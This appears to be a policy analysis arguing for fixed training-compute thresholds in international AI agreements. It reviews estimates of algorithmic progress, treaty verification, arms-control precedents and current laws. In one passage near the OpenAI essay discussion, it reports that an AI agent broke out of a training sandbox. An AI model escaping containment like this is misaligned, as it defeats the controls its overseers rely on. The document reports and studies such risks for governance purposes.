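The method also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. If the developers with the largest budgets have the best algorithms, the fit attributes the gains from their algorithms to their extra compute, so the estimated rate is too low. If developers with small budgets have the best algorithms, the estimate is too high. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho says this objection, raised by Parker Whitfill, is potentially devastating to his own paper. The true growth rate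 could be as much as nine times slower.

### Faster estimates from benchmarks

The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, and loss misses much of what later models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, the method behind the ECI, and related a model's score S to its training compute F:

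S = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in size, so compute explains most of the differences between them. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. Algorithms alone therefore raised capability each year as much as multiplying compute by

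e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. The rate is fourfold a year using the slope from the Llama 2 family and twentyfold using the slope from Llama 3.1. Across all three families, it ranges from no progress to fiftyfold.

A simpler method is to choose a level of capability and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it over time. The slope of the line through these records is the rate of progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, does this for many levels and finds a median rate of sixteenfold a year, which halves the compute needed every 2.9 months. The 60 in the title comes from averaging the slopes, which gives more weight to a few very steep ones. After weighing other evidence, the author expects about twentyfold progress in the coming year, with an 80 percent interval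 from twofold to 200-fold.

The wide interval is justified because each line passes through only a few models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of five every month, or more than 200 million every year.

Epoch AI cites a more reliable comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The difference implies progress of two- to fivefold a year. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

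### Why the estimates differ

Some of the estimates measure catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. Others measure frontier progress, which is the improvement in the methods behind the most capable new models. Matching an existing model is easier because developers know the goal is achievable, can read about methods that worked, and can often train on the earlier model's output.

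Training a model on another model's output is called distillation, and it can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97 percent of the abilities of its "teacher", BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so the saving looks like an algorithmic advance. Distillation also can't produce abilities that are beyond every existing teacher.

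Catch-up rates probably overstate how quickly the threshold for the AGI transition is falling, because no model past the threshold exists yet to serve as a teacher. Once one developer has trained such a model, the catch-up rate applies, and others could follow with far less compute.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress if newer models saw the test questions during training or if developers tuned them for that type of question. A small new model can then match a large old one on the test without matching it in real work. Epoch AI would lower the estimates only slightly to account for this, because models do carry some of their skill over to other tasks.

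The largest complication is that some improvements help big training runs much more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations individually saved less than half the compute, and all of them together made training only about eight times as efficient, far short of the 22,000-fold gain that the historical trend implies.

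They then compared the transformer, which underlies today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger run. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage, even with the poor balance of size and data that developers used before 2022. Correcting that balance also helped more in larger runs. Together, these two changes account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured in orders of magnitude. Those gains total 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year.

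If efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on what researchers compare new models with. For example, the efficiency advantage of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year. The same models show no progress relative to ordinary transformers, because their advantage stays at about twofold.

Better data is another large source of progress. If algorithms had improved tenfold a year, they would have become almost a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch AI doubts that changes in network design could explain such a large gain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of data and design by training small models with every combination of seven network recipes and seven public datasets, one of each for every year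 from 2019 to 2025. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, the newest data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute and the newest recipe only a 3.7-fold increase. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 dataset drew on the whole web and used a trained classifier to pick out useful text.

With both improvements, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, well below the baseline of threefold. This is partly because runs of 10^19 FLOP are too small to benefit from improvements that depend on scale. The tests were also easy multiple-choice questions, and the experiment left out synthetic data, which AI models generate.

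### What happens to a fixed number

At threefold a year, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^24 FLOP after about 4.2 years. At tenfold a year, it will take two years. The time for any such fall is

years = log(C₀ / C) / log(g)

where C₀ is the compute needed now and C is the compute needed later. The table applies this formula to each of the estimates above.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute needed per year | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
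|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pretraining, runs of 10^19 FLOP | 1.57-fold | 10.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, known innovations | 2.1-fold | 6.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining loss | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmarks, most capable models | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10-fold | 2.0 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, overall guess | 20-fold | 1.5 |

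A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 8,000 H100 chips a year, while a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 80 chips the same time and costs about $1 million. Inspectors can find a data center with thousands of chips fairly easily, but 80 chips are harder to find because they fit in a room.

A fixed limit therefore weakens in two ways. Developers who obey it can train more capable models every year, so the regulator has to keep lowering it to prevent that. The dangerous run also becomes small enough for people who ignore the limit to carry out in secret. *The Closing Window* concludes that limits on compute would probably stop working if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The gaming card in Byrnes's estimate could perform about 10^21 FLOP in a year at 40 percent of peak speed. A result that now takes 10^26 FLOP would take only that much in about ten years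 if the compute required fell threefold a year, or in five years if it fell tenfold a year. That calculation assumes that the trend holds down to very small runs, an extrapolation that the 2024 study warned against.

The same formula gives how long a margin of safety lasts. Suppose that the threshold is 10^30 FLOP with today's algorithms and that every developer stays at 10^26. The AI Futures Project's capability score for AI that outperforms top human experts implies roughly this threshold. Better algorithms alone would close the gap in 8.4 years if their efficiency grew threefold a year, and in four years if it grew tenfold. If compute also grew fivefold a year, the gap would close in 3.4 years with threefold progress and 2.4 with tenfold. Holding compute constant delays the crossing by five years if algorithms improve at the slower rate, but by less than two at the faster one. Lowering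 the limit to 10^24 adds 4.2 years at the slower rate and two at the faster one.

These calculations use a constant rate, but AI that speeds up AI research would raise it. If algorithmic progress went twice as fast, the threefold yearly fall would become ninefold, and the compute needed for a given result would fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in 2.1 years instead of 4.2. A regulator could lower the limit on a schedule if the rate were known, but within Epoch AI's 80 percent interval, a hundredfold fall could take anywhere from 14 months to more than six and a half years.

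### Ability from post-training and inference

Most of these rates describe pretraining. Developers publish so little about their post-training compute that nobody has a reliable trend for it. But researchers have measured individual gains, and some are large.

Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and the same amount of additional pretraining would hardly have changed the scores. Part of the gain came from inference, because o1 thinks much longer before it answers.

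DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved 10 percent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition when reinforcement learning began and 71 percent after 8,000 training steps. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as the pretraining.

Researchers can express such gains as the increase in training compute that would have the same effect. Epoch AI lists estimates of about tenfold for early reasoning models on tests like GPQA and MATH, and 5- to 30-fold for most individual post-training techniques. If pretraining improves threefold a year, a tenfold gain equals about two years of progress. A model pretrained with 10^25 FLOP could match an older type of model pretrained with 10^26, at least on questions that reward long reasoning. Gains from separate techniques don't simply multiply, because several techniques may fix the same weakness.

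In 2025, developers' compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that pace it would have caught up with pretraining in about half a year, after which it could grow only as fast as their total compute. A regulator that counts post-training compute therefore now accounts for more of the ability gained from reasoning training than it would have for o1. Its total would still leave out other uses of compute that Epoch AI describes, such as training the reward models that grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and running large models to write training data for smaller ones. Writing the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model.

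Some gains come after all training has ended. The same model becomes more capable when it has access to a web browser or a programming environment, or when a program breaks a long job into steps and checks the results. The amount of compute used to train a model is fixed once training ends, but people who have the model can keep finding better ways to use it. If the weights are public, nobody can undo those improvements.

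Developers can trade training compute against inference compute in both directions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that developers can cut the inference compute for a task about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute in training. Conversely, a developer who is not allowed to do the larger training run could get much of the same performance by using about ten times as much inference compute. This works only over a limited range, so GPT-2, for example, could not prove a theorem with any amount of inference compute.

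Inference is becoming more efficient too. For open-weight models, the inference compute needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, after correcting for cheaper hardware (90 percent interval, 1.5 to 6.8). This makes long reasoning affordable for more people and lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the chips it has. The rate also matters for the feedback between AI and AI research. In Tadepalli's simulations, better software alone produced a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of cases. The share was zero among the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent among the fifth with the fastest.

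The compute needed for an ability is therefore no longer a single number. It depends on how much of the compute goes to pretraining and post-training, whether a stronger model supplied the data, and how much inference each task may use. A claim like "10^27 FLOP is enough to automate AI research" is incomplete unless it specifies these. With a thousand times the inference budget, the threshold could be substantially lower.

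In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) foresaw that this would make regulators' work harder. When ability came mainly from enormous pretraining runs, regulators could watch a few companies with huge clusters and roughly predict what each run would produce. If smaller developers can reach the same abilities by other means, regulators have more developers to watch and less warning. Caputo also thought that pretraining might be reaching its limits, which OpenAI's falling losses in 2026 make less likely. Even so, the other sources of ability remain, and renewed progress in pretraining adds to them.

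### Progress when large runs are restricted

All the measured rates come from years when training compute was growing several-fold annually. If an agreement held compute constant, algorithmic progress might also slow, and a fixed limit would then last longer than the table implies.

The work of Gundlach and colleagues gives two reasons to expect progress to slow under a limit. First, part of the measured progress required no new ideas. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing after the transformer was invented in 2017 because developers trained larger models. Under a limit, this advantage would remain but stop growing. Second, large runs help researchers find improvements, since a method that becomes valuable only at large scale may look useless in a small test.

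Progress could slow drastically under a limit. The innovations whose benefit did not depend on scale improved efficiency by only about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 9 percent a year. At that rate, the threshold would take half a century to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP.

That figure is almost certainly too low as a forecast. It leaves out gains from better data and post-training, and from any future invention as important as the transformer. The evidence for scale dependence is also thin. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the large gains come from extrapolating the trends over several orders of magnitude. But the main conclusion holds under moderate errors in these trends. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents 25 percent larger or smaller, the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the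 gains.

Improvements in data seem to need less compute to discover. Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from better data in runs of 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the compute that a limit of 10^24 would allow. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to them that automated researchers could find many such improvements by trying different datasets and measuring the results. But large models may benefit less from careful filtering because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Most of the datasets were also selected from the same collection of web pages, which limits how much better a selection can get.

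Recent history also suggests that progress can continue without larger runs. Epoch AI found that models improved over the past year although training compute grew little, and thinks better data is a more likely explanation than improvements that depend on scale. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also surpasses GPT-4 with less pretraining compute. However, the developers of these models could learn from other companies' large runs and from the output of larger models, and a worldwide limit would stop the supply of both from growing.

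Whitfill and Wu's results are inconclusive. Tadepalli reports their two estimates of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, laboratories can replace scarce compute with labor fairly easily, and at 0 they need the two in fixed proportions. The estimate is 2.58 when counting all research compute, but −0.10, effectively zero, when counting only experiments at the scale of the largest models. A limit on large runs would barely slow research if the first estimate is right, but could nearly stop it if the second is.

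The effect also depends on what the limit covers. A limit on the size of each training run leaves the chips available, and chips that would have done one run of 10^26 FLOP can do a hundred of 10^24. Runs of that size are larger than GPT-3's, and reasoning training already works well on a model like DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. Researchers could no longer test ideas at the largest scale but could run many more experiments below it. If the 1.57-fold yearly gain in small runs is a fair guide, the compute needed would fall a hundredfold in about ten years. Making this take much longer would probably require restricting the research itself.

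## Why a lasting limit needs a stated threshold

People who draft international agreements mostly want a limit to state a compute threshold, because governments would have to act before they know what a model can do and would have to convince each other that they are keeping to the rule. But nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how much compute the AGI transition takes, and the amount falls every year. A government that wants to stop short of the transition might therefore prefer to forbid "dangerous AI" in general terms and let experts judge each model.

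### Acting before the model exists

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* grants that limiting capabilities directly would be ideal. But developers learn what a model can do only by testing it once it is trained. They can forecast the loss of a large training run, but not which new abilities the model will have. A trained model is a file that people can copy or steal, so a government that finds the danger only after training may be unable to contain it.

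By contrast, a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins. MIRI adds that this makes it hard to cross a compute threshold by accident, which could easily happen with a threshold defined by capability.

Tests also miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where engineers can calculate risks from past accidents and known kinds of failure. It recommends a compute threshold as a pragmatic stand-in for risk. Under this proposal, regulators can still use capability tests to see what models near the threshold can do, and change the threshold if it looks wrong.

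Stopping late also requires harsher rules. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), points out that a limit on training is enough only while no dangerous model exists. Once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, governments also have to control how people run it, which takes more invasive monitoring. If the model can also do AI research, it may find better algorithms that make up for restrictions on chips.

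### A rule that rivals can check

A country that pauses AI development alone gains little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it would probably last a couple of years. Each government therefore needs to know that the others have stopped too. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) says he would not want to take another party's word that it had stopped, and countries might feel the same way.

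Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that weak checking gives states less reason to comply with an agreement, because they can expect to get away with cheating. It also gives them a reason to cheat first, because they suspect their rivals of cheating, and makes others less likely to stop a state that does cheat.

Checking compliance with a limit requires a definition of a breach that all sides accept. A ban on models that could automate AI research does not provide one, because two governments could examine the same model and honestly disagree about whether it is banned. They can check compliance with a cap of 10^24 FLOP by arithmetic. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed take 29 days to perform that many operations. Inspectors who know how many chips were used for a job, and for how long, can tell whether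 it could have exceeded the cap.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the US and China could turn broad goals into concrete claims of this kind in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that inspectors need a verified account of compute even to enforce rules that do not mention it. For instance, a company that has promised to delay using a new model internally could break the promise on chips that nobody monitors.

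Experiments on cooperation also suggest that people work together poorly to avoid a danger when they do not know where it begins. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a game by Barrett and Dannenberg in which ten players together had to buy enough tokens to prevent a loss for everyone. When players knew that the group needed 150 tokens, eight groups out of ten succeeded. When they knew only that the number lay between 145 and 155, four out of ten succeeded. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed.

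Hurlstone and colleagues ran a longer game with 240 people in groups of six. The groups started with a very uncertain threshold, and some received a better estimate halfway through. An estimate accurate to within 10 percent improved cooperation, though not reliably, while one accurate to within 30 percent did not help.

Forecasts of the AGI threshold are uncertain by factors of thousands or more. If these games are any guide, states that tried only to stay below the real danger point would fail to cooperate. A treaty cap gives them a limit they know exactly to aim for instead. There is a little evidence that an artificial limit helps. In another game that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, an intermediate target modestly raised the chance that a group would reach the final one. Negotiators would still face the uncertainty about the real threshold when they decided where to set the cap.

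### A limit that outlasts governments

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. They think superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task, is probably very difficult to make safe, and nobody knows how long that will take. Even if researchers solved the technical problem quickly, governments would want years to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power.

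The United States holds seven or eight presidential elections in thirty years. If the limit is whatever the current government considers dangerous, each new administration can reconsider it, and companies and armed forces will press for a slightly higher limit each time. A stated number remains in force until the parties agree to change it, so anyone who wants a larger training run has to ask openly for a higher one.

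But a threshold lasts only as long as the law that contains it. In 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A treaty is harder to leave than an executive order is to revoke, but its parties must still be able to change the threshold. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it over time, and Heim and Koessler note that regulators may also have reason to raise a threshold if they find that models above it pose little risk. The parties therefore have to agree in advance on how to change it, or every revision will reopen the whole dispute.

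OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published on November 30, 2026, calls for limits on AI but doesn't give a number. Altman and Brockman consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also want to limit it. Downes (2026) quotes their two principles in a short commentary with the same title. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go past each capability threshold.

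Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the shared measure. They would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. They do not say where that threshold lies, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which is too harsh on the second principle because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But without a number or an outside judge, each company can decide for itself whether it can still monitor its models. The window of loss that Pachocki named already gives OpenAI a candidate for that number.

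The essay also shows why a company would want a rule that binds its rivals. Constantin reports that an AI agent had broken out of a training sandbox, and that in September OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models "at a real competitive cost". Shared limits would spare cautious companies that disadvantage only if they could tell when a competitor had exceeded the limit.

### Choosing the level under uncertainty

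The parties to a treaty have to pick a cap without knowing where the danger starts, so the choice depends on how likely each possible threshold is. In 2023 Barnett, one of the two researchers behind the direct approach, gave his own overall estimate for transformative AI. His median was about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, and the standard deviation was about three orders of magnitude. If the distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the threshold lies below a given cap is

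P = Φ((log₁₀(cap) − m) / s)

Here m is the median's power of ten, s is the standard deviation in orders of magnitude, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations from its middle. A cap of 10^26 FLOP is two standard deviations below Barnett's median, which gives a chance of about 2 percent. A cap of 10^24, the level that MIRI proposes, gives about 0.4 percent.

Those chances are underestimates for a cap that starts today, because algorithms have improved since 2023. If the compute needed has fallen threefold a year for three years, the median is now about 10^30.6 FLOP, and the chances rise to 6 percent and 1.4 percent.

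The last row of the table shows what would change if the threshold were much closer. It uses an invented distribution, not a forecast, with a median of 10^27 FLOP and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude.

| Distribution | Chance that the threshold is below 10^24 | Chance that it is below 10^26 | Cap that leaves a 1% chance | Harm needed to justify the lower cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
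| Barnett, 2023 algorithms | 0.4% | 2% | 10^25 | 53 times its cost |
| Barnett, converted to 2026 algorithms | 1.4% | 6% | 4 × 10^23 | 20 times its cost |
| Invented example | 7% | 31% | 2 × 10^22 | 4 times its cost |

The last column compares the two caps. Lowering the cap from 10^26 to 10^24 causes losses, mainly the benefits of the models that nobody may train. It also reduces the chance of crossing the threshold, by 1.9 percentage points in the first row and by 24 points in the last. The lower cap is worthwhile if the harm from crossing is more than 53 times as large as those losses in the first row, or more than four times as large in the last.

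Crossing the threshold might not end in disaster. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent. If one crossing in ten led to disaster, the disaster would have to be ten times as bad to justify the lower cap. Someone who considered the disaster a hundred times as bad as the lower cap would then choose 10^24 with the invented distribution, and 10^26 with either version of Barnett's. Two governments with the same values could therefore want very different caps if they disagree about where the threshold is.

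The three rows don't account for the models that developers have already trained with around 10^26 FLOP. Suppose these models proved that such runs are safe with present algorithms, so that a forecaster could remove all the probability below 10^26. The distributions would still give different near-term forecasts. After another tenfold gain in efficiency, a run of 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to one of 10^27 today. The chance that it crossed the threshold would be about 6 percent with Barnett's converted distribution and 28 percent with the invented one. The existing models also don't fully prove that such runs are safe, because people keep finding ways to get more capability out of finished models.

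Barnett's estimate is also for transformative AI, and a government that wanted to prevent the automation of AI research would probably have to assume a lower median.

### What a wrong level costs

MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. Governments can raise a cap that proves too low, but they cannot undo a catastrophe that follows from one that is too high. But the comparison assumes there is a cliff, and the lower estimates of Cunningham and colleagues imply a gradual slope instead.

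Slowing AI development also has major downsides. MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would give up a huge amount of value. Some of that value would be in medicine and science, and the loss would grow as long as the cap stayed in place.

A low cap is also harder to enforce, because smaller runs are easier to hide and more developers can afford them. Heim and Koessler warn that a low threshold burdens both companies whose models turn out to be harmless and the regulators who have to check them. They would let developers drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary for a given model. That makes a low threshold tolerable for reporting or security requirements, but it does not help with a ban on training, since nobody can show that a model is harmless before it is trained.

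Opponents of a low cap would have plenty of money. Scher compares AI with CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The CFC market was worth around $10 billion when governments agreed to ban the chemicals, while Nvidia's shares were worth $4 trillion in August 2025. A company's share value is not comparable to the size of a market, and Scher estimates that the AI industry is roughly 30 times as large as the CFC industry was.

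To enforce a low cap, governments would have to monitor many data centers and keep track of researchers, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse this power. They consider the alternative worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world.

A cap can also preserve one country's lead in AI over others. MIRI's agreement would let people keep using models trained before it took effect, including models above the cap, so whoever had the best ones would keep an advantage. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. A cap far below the best American models would probably need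 extra terms, such as limits on how the United States could use those models.

### Two treaties with numbers in them

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, allowed each side 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers carrying up to 6,000 warheads. The United States and Russia got below these limits by the December 2001 deadline and stayed there until the treaty expired in 2009.

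The warhead total was only a rough measure of destructive power. START assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, and it counted a bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead, even though it could carry many bombs. But each side could check the other's total. According to Baker, the two countries declared the number, type and location of their weapons and verified the declarations with satellites, radar and on-site inspections, which mostly involved simple measurements. Baker examined the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty, including START's, and found no known major failures.

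The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set precise limits, fixing the battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3 and limiting any single cruiser to 10,000 tons. The battleship limits held for more than a decade. The cruiser limit led navies that had mostly built smaller cruisers to start building them up to 10,000 tons. The treaty provided for no inspections, and some of the cruisers that Japan and Italy built were more than a thousand tons over the limit. Japan resented its smaller share of battleships and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and a new naval race began.

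Both treaties set clear numerical limits, so a number alone does not explain why one lasted. START also had thorough inspections and equal limits for both sides. But inspections can fail if they cover only the sites a state declares. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors repeatedly missed secret facilities under an earlier system, and that Iraq came close to building a weapon before governments strengthened inspections. Inspectors could miss a hidden data center in the same way.

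States have sometimes avoided particular weapons without a formal agreement. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) gives neutron bombs and certain kinds of bayonets as examples, but it also finds that arms control is more likely to succeed when there are clear lines. Everyone can recognize a bayonet without a treaty to define it, but a model trained with 10^27 FLOP looks much like one trained with 10^25, so there is no obvious place to stop between them without a stated threshold.

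Nuclear treaties are an imperfect guide to AI in other ways. Scher points out that governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI, and that a more useful AI model is also more dangerous. But while a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, a superintelligence that nobody could control would also threaten the country that built it. Leaders who believed this would have a reason to comply with a treaty even if they could cheat.

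### Objections to a number

A treaty can set an exact limit, such as 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP, even though nobody knows exactly how much compute is dangerous. MIRI admits this uncertainty about its own number and calls the choice a gamble. A speed limit of 50 kilometers an hour similarly gives drivers and the police the same rule without implying that 51 is deadly. A more practical difficulty is that the methods for counting FLOP are still partly ambiguous, as MIRI acknowledges. If two methods differed by a factor of two, states could argue over any run near the cap, so the treaty would have to specify the method as well as the number.

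Developers would also treat the cap as a target, as the navies did with cruisers. They would train up to the limit and look for further gains from post-training, better data and longer reasoning. In 2024, before reasoning models, Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could set a threshold about an order of magnitude lower to allow for later improvements in post-training, but that margin may no longer be enough.

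*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too imperfect a proxy for risk to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler mostly agree. They would use compute to identify the models that regulators should examine, then use tests and risk assessments to decide which precautions are necessary. Rules based on demonstrated danger would not restrict harmless large models and could catch a dangerous small one that a compute cap would miss. A developer could also pause a training run at intervals to test the unfinished model, which would partly solve the problem of learning about its abilities too late.

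This approach depends on the quality of the tests. MIRI notes that testers often fail to bring out everything a model can do, and that test results may not carry over to the real world. A test can show that a model is dangerous, but a model that passes may still have abilities nobody looked for. Waiting for evidence and using compute only to trigger closer examination makes sense in ordinary regulation, where a government can withdraw a product after a mistake. The case for a firm cap is stronger when a mistake could be irreversible and states do not trust each other's tests. A treaty could still use test results, for example by letting a technical body lower the cap as soon as a test revealed a danger, while requiring every member's agreement to raise it.

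## Fixed limits on training compute

The compute thresholds now in law determine which developers have extra duties, but none of them forbids a training run. People who want a lasting limit have proposed banning training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, with inspections to enforce the bans.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission expected this threshold to cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, the most advanced models when negotiators agreed on the number. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model or change the threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk have had extra duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission can fine them from August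 2026.

A model's legal status can depend on which compute the regulator counts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. But the Act also counts compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which would probably push the total over the threshold.

American measures have used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article. No known model had reached 10^26 FLOP at the time, so the order was mainly a way to get early notice of the next generation of models. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models that learn mainly from biological sequences such as DNA, because such models could be dangerous at a much smaller size. Neither threshold has had legal force since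 President Trump revoked the order.

California's legislature then passed Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Fine-tuning such a model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have counted as creating a new one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, arguing in part that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous.

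A year later Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 and has been in force since January 2026. Developers above the threshold must report serious safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as letting companies design their own precautions while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California may go further, as *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for mandatory standards, independent testing throughout training and a power to order emergency shutdowns.

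Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported Senate Bill 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 instead. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models, and that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, escaped regulation for this reason. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its rivals because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

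### MIRI's ban on large training runs

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets two main thresholds, at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Anyone may train a model below the first without permission. Between the two, a developer must first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors from the United States and China at the data center then check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both sides must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. During the run, the treaty's technical body can examine the unfinished model and order a pause if its abilities look worrying.

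The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, although the technical body may make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Developers cannot reduce their total by switching to less precise arithmetic, because the draft counts the operations in the format they used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

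The draft treaty has a separate rule for models that predate it. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot take those back, so the draft lets people keep using them but caps further post-training at 10^23 FLOP. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about six times that much. It took roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the approximately 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. The cap does not cover better prompts, tools or longer reasoning, which leave the model's parameters unchanged.

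The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. They cite three dangers. Steady algorithmic progress would eventually let people train dangerous models on home computers, which governments might be unable to monitor and should not want to monitor. A sudden advance could do the same with little warning. The transformer, for example, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Researchers might also find an approach unlike deep learning that needs so little compute that a limit on FLOP would be useless.

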